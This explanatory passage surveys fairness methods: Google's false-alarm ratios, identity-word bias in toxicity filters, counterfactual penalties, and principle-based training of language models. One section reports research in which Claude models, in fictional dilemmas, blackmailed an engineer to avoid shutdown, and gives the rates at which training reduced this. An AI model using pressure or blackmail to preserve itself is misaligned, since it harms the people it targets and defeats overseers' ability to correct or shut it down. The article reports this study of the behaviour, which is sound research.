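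Google first replaced its linear model with a neural network with one hidden layer. It then tried two fairness methods, an adversary and a penalty on the correlation between score and group, both applied to permitted items. The table gives the false-alarm rate for the paper's Group 1 divided by the rate for other users.

| Model | Ratio of false-alarm rates |
|---|---|
| Original linear model | 2.62 |
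| Neural network | 1.44 |
| Neural network with adversary | 1.04 |
| Neural network with correlation penalty | 1.05 |

Most of the improvement came from the better model, before Google added any fairness objective. The adversary removed most of the remaining gap and also lowered the false-alarm rate for Group 1. The correlation penalty did about as well and was easier to train reliably. Elsewhere the paper gives a different ratio for the original model, 5.3, perhaps because only one of the two figures accounts for item difficulty.

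A penalty for Group 1 barely helped Group 2, whose ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.31. Adding a penalty for each group lowered the ratio to 1.11, but Group 2's own false-alarm rate did not fall. The ratio must have improved because other users had more false alarms, a form of levelling down.

These measurements came from rated samples, not from what happened to users after a new model went live. Google also withheld the product's name, the identity of the groups and the error rates, citing the sensitivity of the tests. Without the error rates, readers can't tell whether a ratio of 1.05 describes a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of permitted items or 20% of them.

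### Identity words in toxicity filters

Filters that detect abusive comments can treat words for groups of people as signs of abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If a tenth of all comments are toxic, 60% of the comments containing it are toxic, so a filter can improve its accuracy by treating the word as evidence of abuse. It then wrongly flags comments in which people mention their own identity. The researchers added harmless text containing such words to the training data, which reduced the bias without lowering overall performance.

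A training-time constraint can target this shortcut directly. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared sentences such as "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". If x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with a different identity word and g is the model's raw output, training minimises

average classification error + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

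This penalty made predictions depend less on the identity word and did not harm the filter's performance. Its effect on differences in error rates between groups varied. The domain rule behind the penalty has exceptions, because a sentence that is harmless about one group may repeat an insulting stereotype about another.

Another approach looks for patterns that have the same link to toxicity across several sets of training comments. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues trained toxicity filters this way on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. These filters were more accurate and fairer than filters trained without this constraint. The researchers created the difference between the training and test data themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a test on another website's comments would be.

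### Fairness objectives and written principles in language models

Developers can also add a fairness objective when they fine-tune a language model, that is, train a general text predictor further for a particular use. For example, they could write pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and penalise differences in the model's ratings. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, can include the same penalty. Testing the model only on more applications of this kind would not show whether it had become fairer in general. A stronger test would use a different task, such as writing references or summarising medical records.

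In training on written principles, a developer writes documents that describe the intended behaviour and the reasons for it, and the model learns from these documents or from answers that follow them. This is not a constraint in the mathematical sense, because the training has no formula for how far the model violates a principle. The developer therefore can't set a tolerance or raise a multiplier until the model meets that tolerance. It is still useful to compare whether the effects of this training carry over to new situations.

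In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the company's Claude language models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. After training on about 10,000 examples of refusing in very similar dilemmas, it still misbehaved in 15%. Explaining the ethical reasons in the example answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and adding more examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

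Training on a different kind of conversation gave the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice based on Anthropic's written principles. The model trained on them also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour than models trained on dilemmas like those in the original test. However, when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match the principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so much of the benefit came from the quality of the answers and not just from the change of setting.

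Documents about the principles, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, also lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models that received identical fine-tuning learned different values if they had first been trained on documents about different principles.

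Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in medical imaging, where directly improving the measured result can produce a model that does well only under familiar conditions. But *Teaching Claude Why* is a company's account of its own models, and its experiments concern misconduct by the model, not unequal treatment of people. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone might still rate two equally qualified applicants differently because of their names.
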